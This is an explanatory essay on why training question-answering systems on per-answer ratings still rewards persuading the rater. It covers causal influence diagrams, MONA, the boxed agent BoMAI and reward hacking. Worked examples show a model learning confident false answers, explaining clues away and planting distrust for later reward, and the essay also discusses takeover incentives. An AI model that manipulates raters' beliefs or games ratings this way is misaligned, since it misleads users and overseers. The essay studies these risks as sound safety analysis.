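# Why rating each answer separately still rewards persuading the rater

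## How a question-answering system learns from ratings

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer in ordinary language. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are the familiar kind, but researchers were weighing the safety of such systems before chat assistants became common. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, had in mind a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis, or a politician who wants to know which climate policy to choose. (A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that marks a system's decisions and its rewards.)

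Modern question-answering systems begin as language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. This training alone does not make them good at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw language model, supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention a deadline under a gambling law and what sort of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, which received further training, replies with two sentences about Bush and stops.

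A question-answering system goes through several kinds of further training, and the one that uses ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgments of answers.

### One answer, from question to update

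Suppose the training material includes a driver's question: "Why does my car make a grinding noise when I brake?" The system picks its words with some randomness, so it might write a quite different answer on another attempt. This variety lets training favor some answers over others.

The rater, also called the overseer or supervisor, is whoever reads an answer and scores it. Reading changes what the rater believes. A rater who may have had no idea why brakes grind now thinks worn brake pads are the likely cause, and also thinks that the answer was good, or vague. The rater turns that opinion of the answer into a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make answers like this one more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this same loop as part of how the company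 trains the models in ChatGPT.

The system learns from the rater's opinion after reading the answer, not from the car itself, so if the rater is mistaken, the update trains the system toward that mistake.

People are too slow to read every answer that a training run produces, so developers usually put a second model in their place. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT's training then followed. They hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same request, and had them rank the answers from best to worst. From rankings on about 33,000 requests they trained a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The numbers have a definite meaning in pairs. If the reward model scores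 two answers r₁ and r₂, the implied probability that a labeler prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The final stage of training then ran on some 31,000 further requests with no human reading the answers at all. The reward model scored each one. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the system drifted from its starting point, because a system that trains too hard against a reward model can end up with answers that score well without being good.

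A reward model predicts a labeler's choices roughly as well as a second labeler would. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model is trained to predict what labelers prefer, whether or not they are right, so it also learns any bias they share toward a certain tone or length. Lambert lists several such biases that developers have met in practice, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the reader.

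### Why developers use ratings at all

Some answers can be checked without a rater. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run a piece of code to test whether it works. Developers now train heavily on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Much of what people ask for has no answer key to check a response against. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. The only evidence of which is better is what readers think. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in the InstructGPT data, and question answering made up about 15%.

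Other questions have a true answer, but it arrives too late to use in training. Everitt and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to secure a healthy climate 100 years from now. In principle, one could follow the advice for a century and then give the reward, but if the advice was bad, the world would already have followed it. A person can judge the advice immediately.

Judging answers is also easier than writing them, and most people can pick the better of two explanations without being able to write either. But as Lambert points out, the answer a labeler chooses is often not the correct one, only preferable to the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

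### The rater and the asker

The asker is the person who asked the question and will use the answer, here the driver with the noisy brakes. Sometimes the asker is also the rater. ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used those marks as an additional reward signal for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means the reply had a real fault, but that users' feedback sometimes favors the more agreeable answer.

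A paid annotator rates answers to questions that someone else asked. The annotator never hears the noise and never learns what the garage found. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT had to infer from the text alone what a stranger wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss what the user really meant. Annotators also follow instructions about what to prioritize. When the aims conflicted, the InstructGPT researchers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

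It is not obvious whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. Lambert treats the question as unsettled and traces it to the researcher John Schulman. Drivers know more about their own cars than a separate rater would, and they have a stake in the truth. But they also have opinions that an answer can flatter, and they usually rate the answer before anyone has checked the brakes. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth, but it is awkward in practice because a live conversation cannot easily stop after every reply while somebody else scores it.

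Developers now use language models instead of people for much of the rating because the models cost far less. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human ratings as a competitive asset, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows what proportion of their ratings comes from people.

### Persuading and informing

One answer to the driver's question might say that the pads have probably worn down to the metal, and that the driver can check by looking through the wheel at the pad beside the disc. If only a sliver remains, that is the cause, and if there is plenty left, the noise comes from something else. Another answer might call the noise a classic sign of worn pads, add that mechanics hear it every day, and congratulate the driver on catching it early.

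Both answers may leave the driver sure that the pads are to blame. If the pads are fine and the real problem is a small stone lodged behind the disc, a driver who follows the first answer will look at the pads, see plenty of material, and stop believing that answer, while a driver who has only the second will be as sure as before.

From here on, to inform means to raise the rater's confidence because the answer is right and the rater can see why. To persuade means to raise it whether or not the answer is right. Persuading in this sense doesn't require lying or intent, and the second answer could well be true. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws a similar distinction for systems that affect people's preferences. It aims to remove the system's incentive to change preferences for the sake of its own score, without preventing changes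 that come from good arguments or evidence.

The same answer can inform one rater and merely persuade another. The first answer suggests a test that involves looking through the wheel, but a paid annotator has no wheel to look through and so can't get a result. To the annotator, the first answer's only advantage over the second is that it sounds more careful.

### When only the current rating counts

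In the general form of reinforcement learning a system takes many steps and collects a reward after each, and training maximizes the total. A discount factor, written γ and set somewhere between 0 and 1, fixes how much the later rewards weigh:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

One answer might earn a rating of 7 and be followed by an answer that earns 5. A different answer might earn only 4 but leave the user so reliant on the system that the next answer earns 9. With γ = 1 the totals are 12 and 13, so training favors the answer that makes the user reliant. With γ = 0.5 they are 9.5 and 8.5, so training favors the other answer. With γ = 0 they are 7 and 4, and later ratings have no effect, however high, because they are multiplied by zero.

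Training of this last kind is myopic optimization, which maximizes the reward of the current step and ignores later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on the approach, that a discount of 0 is equivalent to a horizon of one step, where a step ends as soon as the system receives a reward or any response it could react to. For a system that answers questions, one answer is one step. Per-answer approval is then a score for one answer on its own, and that score is the answer's whole training signal.

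Ordinary RLHF already comes close to rating each answer separately. In the InstructGPT setup, each episode consisted of a random customer request, one response and one reward, so the answer had no influence on which request came next. The technical literature usually gives the discount factor for RLHF as 1, but this applies only among the words within a single answer, so that the reward credits the answer as a whole. No credit carries over to the next answer. Developers can also treat a long conversation as a single episode with many steps, as Lambert mentions, and a system trained that way does get credit for how its early answers affect later rewards.

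### A short-sighted training signal and a short-sighted system

Myopic optimization is a way of training a system. It does not guarantee myopic cognition, in which the trained system chooses its answers without regard to their long-term consequences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one word at a time, yet produce coherent paragraphs. They also allow that a system might pursue a strategy over many steps for reasons that its reinforcement learning never rewarded, for instance because of a "character" that its developers had instilled by other means.

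Long-term incentives can also return through an outer training loop. Krueger and colleagues had a simple learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting gave more reward in the current round and cooperating gave more over time. A learner with a discount of 0, which counts only the current round's reward, should therefore defect, and some did. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With that loop, learners could end up cooperating with their future selves even though their discount was still 0. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the game, so that none stayed to benefit from its earlier cooperation, removed the effect here but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

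These are toy problems, and their outer loop selected on results that built up over many rounds, so strictly they do not show a myopically trained system beginning to plan. The finding matters because real development has outer loops too. Before a launch, OpenAI tries candidate models on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company that keeps whichever version people use more is selecting on something that no single rating measured, whatever discount factor it trains with.

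Even so, Everitt and colleagues credit question-answering systems with two advantages over systems that act in the world: they do not affect it directly, and they do not plan long-term. Many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers, such as gathering resources or winning someone's trust over months in order to exploit it, benefit a system only later, so training that counts only the current answer's rating does not reward them.

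Even when a system can gain only from the rating of its current answer, the rater reads that answer before scoring it. People therefore dispute whether this short horizon removes the reward for persuasion. If it does not, the remaining question is how much harm persuasion can still do.

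## Why one rated answer is enough to reward persuasion

The argument that a one-answer horizon leaves the reward for persuasion in place has four premises:

1. Training makes an answer more likely when the rater scores it highly and less likely when the rater scores it poorly, and no other answer's score counts.
2. The rater reads the answer before scoring it, and the score depends on what the rater believes after reading.
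3. The wording and content of the answer affect what the rater believes.
4. On some questions, a convincing wrong answer earns a higher average score than an honest right one.

Training therefore makes the convincing wrong answer more likely on those questions. This argument doesn't depend on a second answer or a plan, so it still holds when the discount factor is zero.

Most of this argument only describes how rating works. But it also assumes that some convincing wrong answers score higher than honest right ones, and that premise needs defending. It is a claim about people, and it is false for many questions. For example, a rater who can do a sum will not reward the wrong total. The premise holds only where raters sometimes miss a mistake and, when they miss it, prefer the mistaken answer to the honest one. The preference is necessary because if raters gave an unnoticed error the same score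 as an honest answer, even a small chance of noticing the error would make the honest answer score higher on average.

Persuasion can raise the ratings of correct answers too, though the effect is clearest with wrong ones. If raters score a correct diagnosis higher when it opens with "this is a classic sign", the system will learn in training to open that way, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

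### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a small stone has lodged behind the disc of the car with the grinding brakes. The driver's question mentions a gravel road, which an annotator who knows cars would recognize as a clue. The annotator can only approve or disapprove of the answer. The system might write a hedged true answer, that a stone may have got behind the disc but a mechanic would have to take the wheel off to be sure. Or it might write a confident false one, that the pads have worn out and the driver should replace them.

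The probabilities in this example are invented. The annotator approves the hedged true answer with probability 0.70, because it is sensible but leaves the driver without a firm diagnosis. The annotator approves the confident false answer with probability 0.90 after missing the error and 0.10 after catching it. If c is the chance of catching it, the confident false answer earns on average

0.90 × (1 − c) + 0.10 × c = 0.90 − 0.80c.

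This is more than 0.70 whenever c is below 0.25, so the false answer wins if the annotator catches the error less than 25% of the time.

| Chance of catching the error | Average approval, confident false answer | Average approval, hedged true answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | the false answer |
| 15% | 0.78 | 0.70 | the false answer |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 | neither |
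| 40% | 0.58 | 0.70 | the true answer |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.70 | the true answer |

This annotator cares about the truth and rates the false answer very low whenever they notice the gravel road. But if they rarely notice it, the false answer still gets a higher average rating than the uncertain one, because they prefer a definite diagnosis.

Suppose the annotator catches 15% of such errors and the system starts by writing each answer half the time. The average approval is then 0.74. The false answer scores 0.04 above that average and the true answer 0.04 below it, so over many such questions the updates move the system toward the false answer. This can happen even if the system does not represent the answer as false or represent the annotator at all.

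The 25% figure depends on the invented probabilities, and some of them matter more than others. If h is the approval rate for the hedged true answer, m the rate for a missed error and k the rate for a caught one, the false answer wins when

c < (m − h) / (m − k).

If the annotator never approves a caught error, k falls from 0.10 to 0 and the threshold drops only from 25% to about 22%. If k stays at 0.10 but the annotator approves the hedged true answer 80% of the time instead of 70%, the threshold drops to 12.5%. In this example, the system's honesty depends more on how often raters approve honest doubt than on how harshly they treat errors they catch, partly because approval can't go below zero. On a scale where a caught error could score −5, the threshold would be about 3%.

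Training that counts only the current answer's rating removes the reward for making someone reliant on the system, but it also removes the penalty when that person later discovers a lie. Suppose that the driver did the rating, again caught 15% of errors on first reading, and came back a week later with another question. After the hedged true answer, the driver might rate the next reply 0.80 on average. After the false one, having replaced the pads and still hearing the noise, the driver might rate it 0.40. Training that counted both ratings in full would compare 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50 for the true answer with 0.78 + 0.40 = 1.18 for the false one, and would favor the true answer. Training that counts only the first rating compares 0.70 with 0.78 and favors the false answer.

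### The same situation as a graph

Nobody knows numbers like these for most real raters and questions. A causal influence diagram doesn't need them. It shows only which things affect which others, and that is enough to work out where a system could gain by changing something.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds these diagrams from three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node stands for what it is rewarded for, and every other variable is a structure node. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node also means that the system can see that variable when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

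A single rated answer needs four nodes. The question is a structure node, since the system has no say in it. The answer is the decision node, and an arrow runs into it from the question because the system reads the question before answering. The rater's belief is another structure node. It covers what the rater thinks, after reading, about the brakes and about the quality of the answer, so it receives arrows from both the question and the answer. The rating is the utility node, with an arrow from the rater's belief. The part that matters here is the chain

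answer → rater's belief → rating.

A fifth node represents what the rater knew about cars beforehand. This knowledge also affects the rater's belief, so an arrow runs from it to the belief. The system's answer can't affect this knowledge, because the rater had it before the answer existed, so no arrow runs from the answer to it.

A graph of this kind contains no quantities. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from the model, which adds the possible values of each variable and the probabilities that connect them. In the paper's burglar alarm example, a graph can show that burglars and small earthquakes both set off the alarm, but only a model can show how often each does.

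### What counts as an incentive to control something

In their 2019 paper, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues said that a system had an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could earn more reward by being able to set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this includes things the system can't bring about. A chess program would always have such an incentive on whether its opponent resigns immediately. A question-answering system would have one on the rater's prior knowledge, since an ignorant rater misses more errors, even though its answer can't change what the rater already knew.

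Their replacement tests whether the system can raise its reward through the variable, using the decision it really has. They illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test results directly and also through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, they ask what the test results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. If this change in attendance would change the results, attendance is a route by which the decision affects them. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision does not affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on illness.

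In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use the same construction to define an instrumental control incentive. Let X be a variable, let d be a decision that the system could have made, and let X_d be the value X would have taken under d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X, given what it observes, if for every optimal policy

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

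A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the system observes, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability, and U is the total reward that the policy earns. U(X_d) is the total reward it would earn if X took the value it would have under an alternative decision d, while the policy's own decision kept all its other effects. Carey and colleagues state that the inequality has to hold for only one such d.

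For the annotator who catches 15% of errors, the optimal policy is to write the confident false answer, which gets an expected rating of 0.78. Now suppose the annotator reads that answer but forms the belief that the hedged true answer would have produced. The expected rating falls to 0.70, because the rating depends only on the belief. Because changing the belief changes the expected rating, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the annotator's belief.

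Checking the inequality requires numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone shows whether it can hold. In a diagram with one decision, at least one way of filling in the probabilities produces an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to a utility node.

The proof has two parts. If no chain leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the system does, and if no chain leads from X to a utility node, then changing X doesn't change the reward. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal. The second part proves the other direction with a simple model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable along the chain copies the one before it. The system does best by choosing 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X instead had the value it takes when the system chooses 0, the reward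 would be 0.

The path from the answer through the rater's belief to the rating meets the condition, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the rater's belief. It admits none on the rater's prior knowledge, because no arrow leads there from the answer.

The system also has no incentive to influence the driver's belief, as long as someone else rates the answer. The driver may buy new pads because of the answer, but no arrow leads from the driver's belief to the annotator's rating. Everitt and colleagues treat such effects as side effects, which the definition of an incentive deliberately excludes. A system trained on annotators' ratings therefore has no incentive to deceive the people who will use its answers, but if it learns to write what convinces annotators, the driver gets the same text.

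The closest example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram shows that the system can have an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir strong emotions would raise the click rate. Everitt and colleagues connect this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would try to manipulate its overseers to obtain reward. In their terms, such a system has an instrumental control incentive on the overseers' behavior.

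### Answers checked against a fixed label

In supervised learning, someone decides the right output independently of the system's answer. A person labels a photograph "cat", the system guesses, and the reward depends on whether the guess matches the label. When Everitt and colleagues compared safety proposals in 2019, they drew this as a graph in which the question affects the label, and the label and the answer both affect the reward, but the answer does not affect the label. Because the system cannot influence the label, the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on it, even though the reward depends on it. Automatic proof checking has the same structure, since no wording will make the program accept a bad proof.

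If a mechanic had written "stone" on a form and training compared the system's answer with the form, the confident false answer would earn nothing, however convincing it was. A mechanic can be wrong, of course, and a system trained on the form would then learn the mechanic's mistake. But the mistake would be there already, whatever the system wrote. With a rating, the answer can cause the very mistake that earns it a good score. (A fixed label is not always available even where somebody can check the facts, because people may act on a prediction and so make it come true.)

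Everitt and colleagues place act-based agents in the same category as supervised learning. The term comes from a 2015 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and describes systems that go by a person's short-term preferences about each act. The classification is puzzling at first if the person forms a preference only after reading what the system has written. One way to make sense of it is to treat the label as a table that lists, for every possible answer, the score the rater would give after reading it. The system's answer picks out an entry but cannot change the table, so the diagram shows no incentive to control it.

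But the entries already include the effect of reading. For the annotator who catches 15% of errors, the table has 0.78 next to the confident false answer and 0.70 next to the hedged true one, so a system that looks for the highest entry still chooses the false answer. Two people can therefore draw accurate diagrams of the same training process, one with a node for the rater's belief and one without, and only the first diagram will show an incentive to influence that belief. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that whoever draws a diagram has some freedom to merge variables or leave them out.

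A reward model is nearly a working version of this table. It scores an answer without a person forming a belief about it, but it still rewards persuasion because it was trained on scores from people who had read the answers before judging them.

*Agent Incentives* describes a similar-looking remedy for the system that recommends posts. The developers train a separate model to predict clicks and reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the incentive to cause them disappears. Everitt and colleagues add that the model has to predict what the original user would click on, unaffected by any posts read since. They suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

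That remedy deals with one post's influence on clicks on another. Answer ratings pose a different problem because the rater reads the answer before scoring it. Showing the rater one answer at a time removes the influence of earlier answers but doesn't change how the answer being rated influences the rater.

### What the one-step theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues applied the same criterion to systems that take many steps. Their training method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), gives the system up to two rewards at each step, an immediate reward, rᴵ, and an approval, rᴬ. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead, but the training maximizes only rᴵ + rᴬ for the current step.

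Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper concerns a system that takes action aᵢ at step i of a T-step task, where sᵢ is the first state the action affects. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has a control incentive on every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T. Under MONA, it has a control incentive on sᵢ, the immediate reward rᵢᴵ and the approval rᵢᴬ, but on no later state or reward.

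The proof traces the arrows that lead from an action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on until some later reward. That reward is a utility node, so every state along the way lies on a path from the action to a utility node. Under MONA, the action still affects later states in the same way, but later rewards are not utility nodes for this action. No arrows lead from the later states or rewards to a node that is, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on any of them.

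When a system answers one question and receives one rating, the current step is the only step. The state sᵢ includes a rater who has just read the answer, and the theorem does not remove the control incentive on sᵢ. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA system still has incentives to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater think that the action will lead to desirable outcomes. They also list sycophancy among the problems that MONA cannot solve.

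The MONA paper defines single-step reward hacking as one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself, such as a flattering reply that the rater approves on the spot. In multi-step reward hacking, the system follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to earn the high reward. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking, and the paper's experiments, all on tasks of two or more steps, test whether it does so in practice.

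### How much the diagram proves

If no chain of arrows runs through a variable, the criterion rules out a control incentive on it, whatever the probabilities are. MONA's result about later rewards is of this kind, so it holds for any system that the diagram describes correctly. Finding a chain guarantees only that some choice of probabilities would produce the incentive. Theorem 3.1 states that a MONA system "has" a control incentive on the current state, but the proof establishes only that the diagram allows one.

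To prove the criterion, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which each variable copies the one before it. Applied to ratings, this model describes a rater who believes whatever the answer claims and scores it accordingly. The proof only requires that such a rater be conceivable, so it does not show that any real rater is like that.

In the 2019 paper that introduced intervention incentives, Everitt and colleagues warn that a graph can overestimate incentives, because some sets of probabilities don't produce an incentive that the graph allows. This happens with the annotator who catches exactly 25% of errors. Both answers earn 0.70, and the expected rating stays at 0.70 whichever answer's resulting belief the annotator is given, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the belief. At a catch rate of 24% the incentive returns, but it is worth only 0.008. Everitt and colleagues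 expect that almost all sets of probabilities would produce an incentive where the graph allows one, by analogy with a 1995 result by Christopher Meek about statistical dependence. If they are right, what matters is the size of the incentive. The later paper, *Agent Incentives*, acknowledges that its results don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

The definition also concerns optimal policies, and real training may not reach one. InstructGPT's training included a penalty on drift, and a strong enough penalty of that kind could outweigh a gain of 0.08 in approval. The 2019 paper calls its assumption of perfect rationality almost always unrealistic, but defends it as a guide to what systems tend toward as they become more capable.

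A more basic limitation of the diagram is that it doesn't distinguish informing a rater from persuading one. In both cases, the answer changes the rater's belief, which then affects the rating.

With an annotator who catches 40% of errors, the hedged true answer earns 0.70 and the confident false one earns 0.58, so the optimal policy is to tell the truth. But if the annotator read the hedged true answer while holding the belief that the confident false one would have produced, the expected rating would fall to 0.58. Because the rating depends on the annotator's belief in this way, the system still has an instrumental control incentive on that belief. It gains by shaping what the annotator thinks, and with this annotator the best way to do that is to be honest. A tutor whose pay depends on what the pupils understand has the same kind of incentive. The graph is identical at catch rates of 15%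 and 40%, so you can't tell from it which annotator gets honest answers.

### Adding the truth

To distinguish informing from persuading, the graph must include a node for the truth, which here is whether the noise comes from a stone or from worn pads. For simplicity, suppose drivers mention a gravel road exactly when a stone is the cause. An arrow then runs from the truth to the answer, because the system can see this clue. A second arrow runs from the truth to the rater's belief only if raters sometimes notice the clue too.

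*Agent Incentives* also defines a response incentive, which applies to this larger graph. A system has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would change its decision under some change in that variable. Here, the system has a response incentive on the truth if the best answer depends on what is really wrong with the car, whereas it has a control incentive on the rater's belief if it gains by changing that belief.

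Suppose first that annotators never notice the clue, so the diagram has no arrow from the truth to the rater's belief. The truth then makes no difference to the rating once the answer and the rest of the question are fixed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can ignore such an observation without losing reward, so the diagram admits no response incentive on the truth. The system may have all the evidence it needs to get the diagnosis right, but it can be rated just as highly without using that evidence.

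If annotators sometimes notice errors, the diagram allows a response incentive, but whether there is one depends on the numbers. When the pads really are worn, "your pads have worn out" contains no error to catch, and it earns 0.90 against 0.70 for the hedged answer about a stone. When a stone is to blame, the same confident answer earns 0.90 − 0.80c, where c is the catch rate. At a catch rate of 15% that is 0.78, so the best policy is to blame the pads in both cases and disregard the gravel road. At 40% it is 0.58, so the best policy is to blame the pads when they are worn and suggest a stone when there is one. The ratings therefore give the system a reason to take the truth into account only when the catch rate is above the 25% threshold.

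Even a response incentive on the truth does not guarantee honesty, because a system can use what it knows to mislead. Suppose the system could also write a third answer, which blames the pads and calls the gravel road a coincidence, and that this remark lowers the annotator's chance of catching the error from 40% to 10%. When a stone is to blame, the third answer earns 0.82, more than the hedged truth. The system's answer now depends on the truth, because it explains the clue away only when there is one, and this leaves the annotator worse off.

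A better test of persuasion is to keep an answer's wording fixed, change whether it is true, and see how much the rating changes. With an annotator who catches 40% of errors, the plain claim that the pads have worn out gets 0.90 when it is true and 0.58 when it is false, a difference of 0.32. Adding the remark about coincidence shrinks the difference to 0.08. The catch rate therefore depends partly on the answer, and training favors wordings that lower it. Raters who catch 40% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer of the errors that remain after training on their ratings.

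## The case that a one-answer horizon limits the harm

People who think a one-answer horizon makes a system much safer can fully accept that rating each answer separately still rewards persuading the rater. They argue that this training doesn't reward schemes that would succeed only later. That leaves a tendency to oversell individual answers, which people can look for one answer at a time.

### A belief that pays off later

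Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the driver asks about the grinding noise on Monday and whether to pay a garage for an inspection on Friday, and rates each answer. If the system answers both questions plainly, it gets 0.75 each time. It could instead add to Monday's answer a warning that garages invent faults once they have the wheel off. The driver finds the warning irrelevant and rates Monday's answer 0.60. But by Friday the driver distrusts garages, and gives 0.95 to an answer that advises against the inspection.

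| | Monday's rating | Friday's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the distrust, then agree with it | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Answer plainly both times | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Planting the distrust lowers Monday's rating from 0.75 to 0.60 but raises the later rating by 0.20. Training that counts both ratings in full therefore favors planting it, while training that counts one rating at a time favors the plain answer. If the later rating is weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, planting is favored when 0.20γ is more than the 0.15 lost on Monday, which means when γ is above 0.75.

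The gain grows with the number of later answers. If the distrust raised ten later ratings by 0.20 each, it would add 2.00 in total. No single rating here can exceed 1, so a far-sighted system would gain overall even if Monday's answer scored zero.

A one-answer system can still do harm on Friday. If the driver already distrusts garages for some other reason, the answer that appeals to that distrust earns 0.95, and training favors it. A one-answer horizon removes the reward for creating a belief to use later, but not the reward for using beliefs that people already hold.

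A longer horizon doesn't always favor manipulation. In the earlier brake pad case, counting the second rating favored the truth because the driver had replaced the pads and still heard the noise. But a driver who skips the inspection because of the warning about garages never learns what it would have found, so nothing exposes the warning. Farquhar and colleagues worry about this kind of case because they expect very capable systems to find strategies whose faults people can't detect.

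The protection also depends on the warning lowering Monday's rating. If the driver liked the warning and rated the answer 0.80, one-answer training would favor it too, and it would still raise Friday's rating. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a short-sighted system can take the first step of a longer scheme "by accident" in this way, so they can't prove that short-horizon training rules such schemes out. They consider this much less dangerous than a system searching for such schemes, because schemes that look good for a long time and then turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

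### The boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a hypothetical setup in which a physical boundary sets the agent's horizon. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. The episode ends when the operator leaves, and the agent chooses its messages to maximize the reward from the current episode alone.

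The agent can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received the last reward that it counts, so nothing that happens there can change the episode's total. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any goal will tend to seek power because power makes goals easier to reach. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent might gain most by overpowering the people who provide its reward and then giving itself the maximum forever. BoMAI would gain nothing from a takeover, because it would come too late to increase the agent's reward.

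However, the argument does not protect the operator, who is inside the room. An episode can contain many messages and rewards, and the agent plans across all of them. If the driver were the operator and asked both questions in one episode, the agent would plant the distrust of garages and collect 1.55 in reward. It gains from anything that makes the operator enter higher rewards before leaving, whether good work, flattery or deceit. Cohen and colleagues state that the human in the room is not a safety measure. They include one because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, have no automatic scorer.

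An operator who leaves with a false belief may also act on it outside. The agent gains nothing from those actions, so it has no reason to instill beliefs for their effect on the world, or to avoid instilling harmful ones.

The argument also requires the agent to understand its own situation. BoMAI acts on whichever model of the world it finds most probable, and a mistaken model might predict that events outside the room affect reward inside it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that the agent eventually learns that intervening outside the room does not affect its reward, given a formal assumption that they also examine empirically. The guarantee does not cover early episodes. BoMAI also requires far too much computation for anyone to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.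 Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems could one day borrow the features that make it unambitious.

### Small errors in approval and in reward

BoMAI's operator has to score everything before leaving. Most of the value of a business plan or a line of research shows up later, so either the rater estimates it now or training waits for results. Rohin Shah, who later co-authored MONA, defended relying on estimates in a 2020 exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo, who doubted that short-horizon training brings clear safety benefits.

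Shah's main claim is that small errors in approval are unlikely to reward catastrophic behavior, but small errors in long-run reward can. He uses "approval" to mean a person's judgment of an action, including the consequences the person expects, and the system is trained only on that judgment. He uses "reward" to mean a number assigned to what happens, which the system maximizes over the long run.

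For most simple rewards, a system that maximizes long-run reward can score well by gathering resources and preventing interference, even though nobody chose to reward those things. A system trained on a person's approval of each action earns credit for gathering resources only if the person looks at that action and approves of it. A person whose judgment is slightly off will approve of some slightly bad actions.

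Shah's example is a boat-racing game whose designers gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets without finishing the race. Shah argues that a person scoring each action would not have approved of this. He grants that a person assigning long-run rewards might have caught the problem too, but he thinks people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

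In the two-answer example, suppose Friday's answer deserves only 0.75 and the driver overrates it by 0.20. When training counts only Friday's rating, the error makes that one answer more likely. When training counts both ratings, the error also changes Monday's answer, and this effect grows with every later answer that the driver overrates. The one-answer error can still be large in total, since a system may give the same bad advice to thousands of drivers, but training does not make one answer worse to exploit an error in another answer's rating.

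Shah concedes that if people could specify rewards correctly, approval would be a handicap, because a person would have to work out consequences that the system could otherwise discover for itself. He also agrees that short-horizon training probably won't produce a system that thinks short-sightedly, so his claim covers only what the training signal rewards. And he has in mind a rater more capable than the system, perhaps because other AI systems help with the rating. If the system is more capable, he doesn't expect short-horizon training to be much better than ordinary training. This matters for persuasion because a rater is easiest to mislead when the system knows more.

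### Why approval goes with a short horizon

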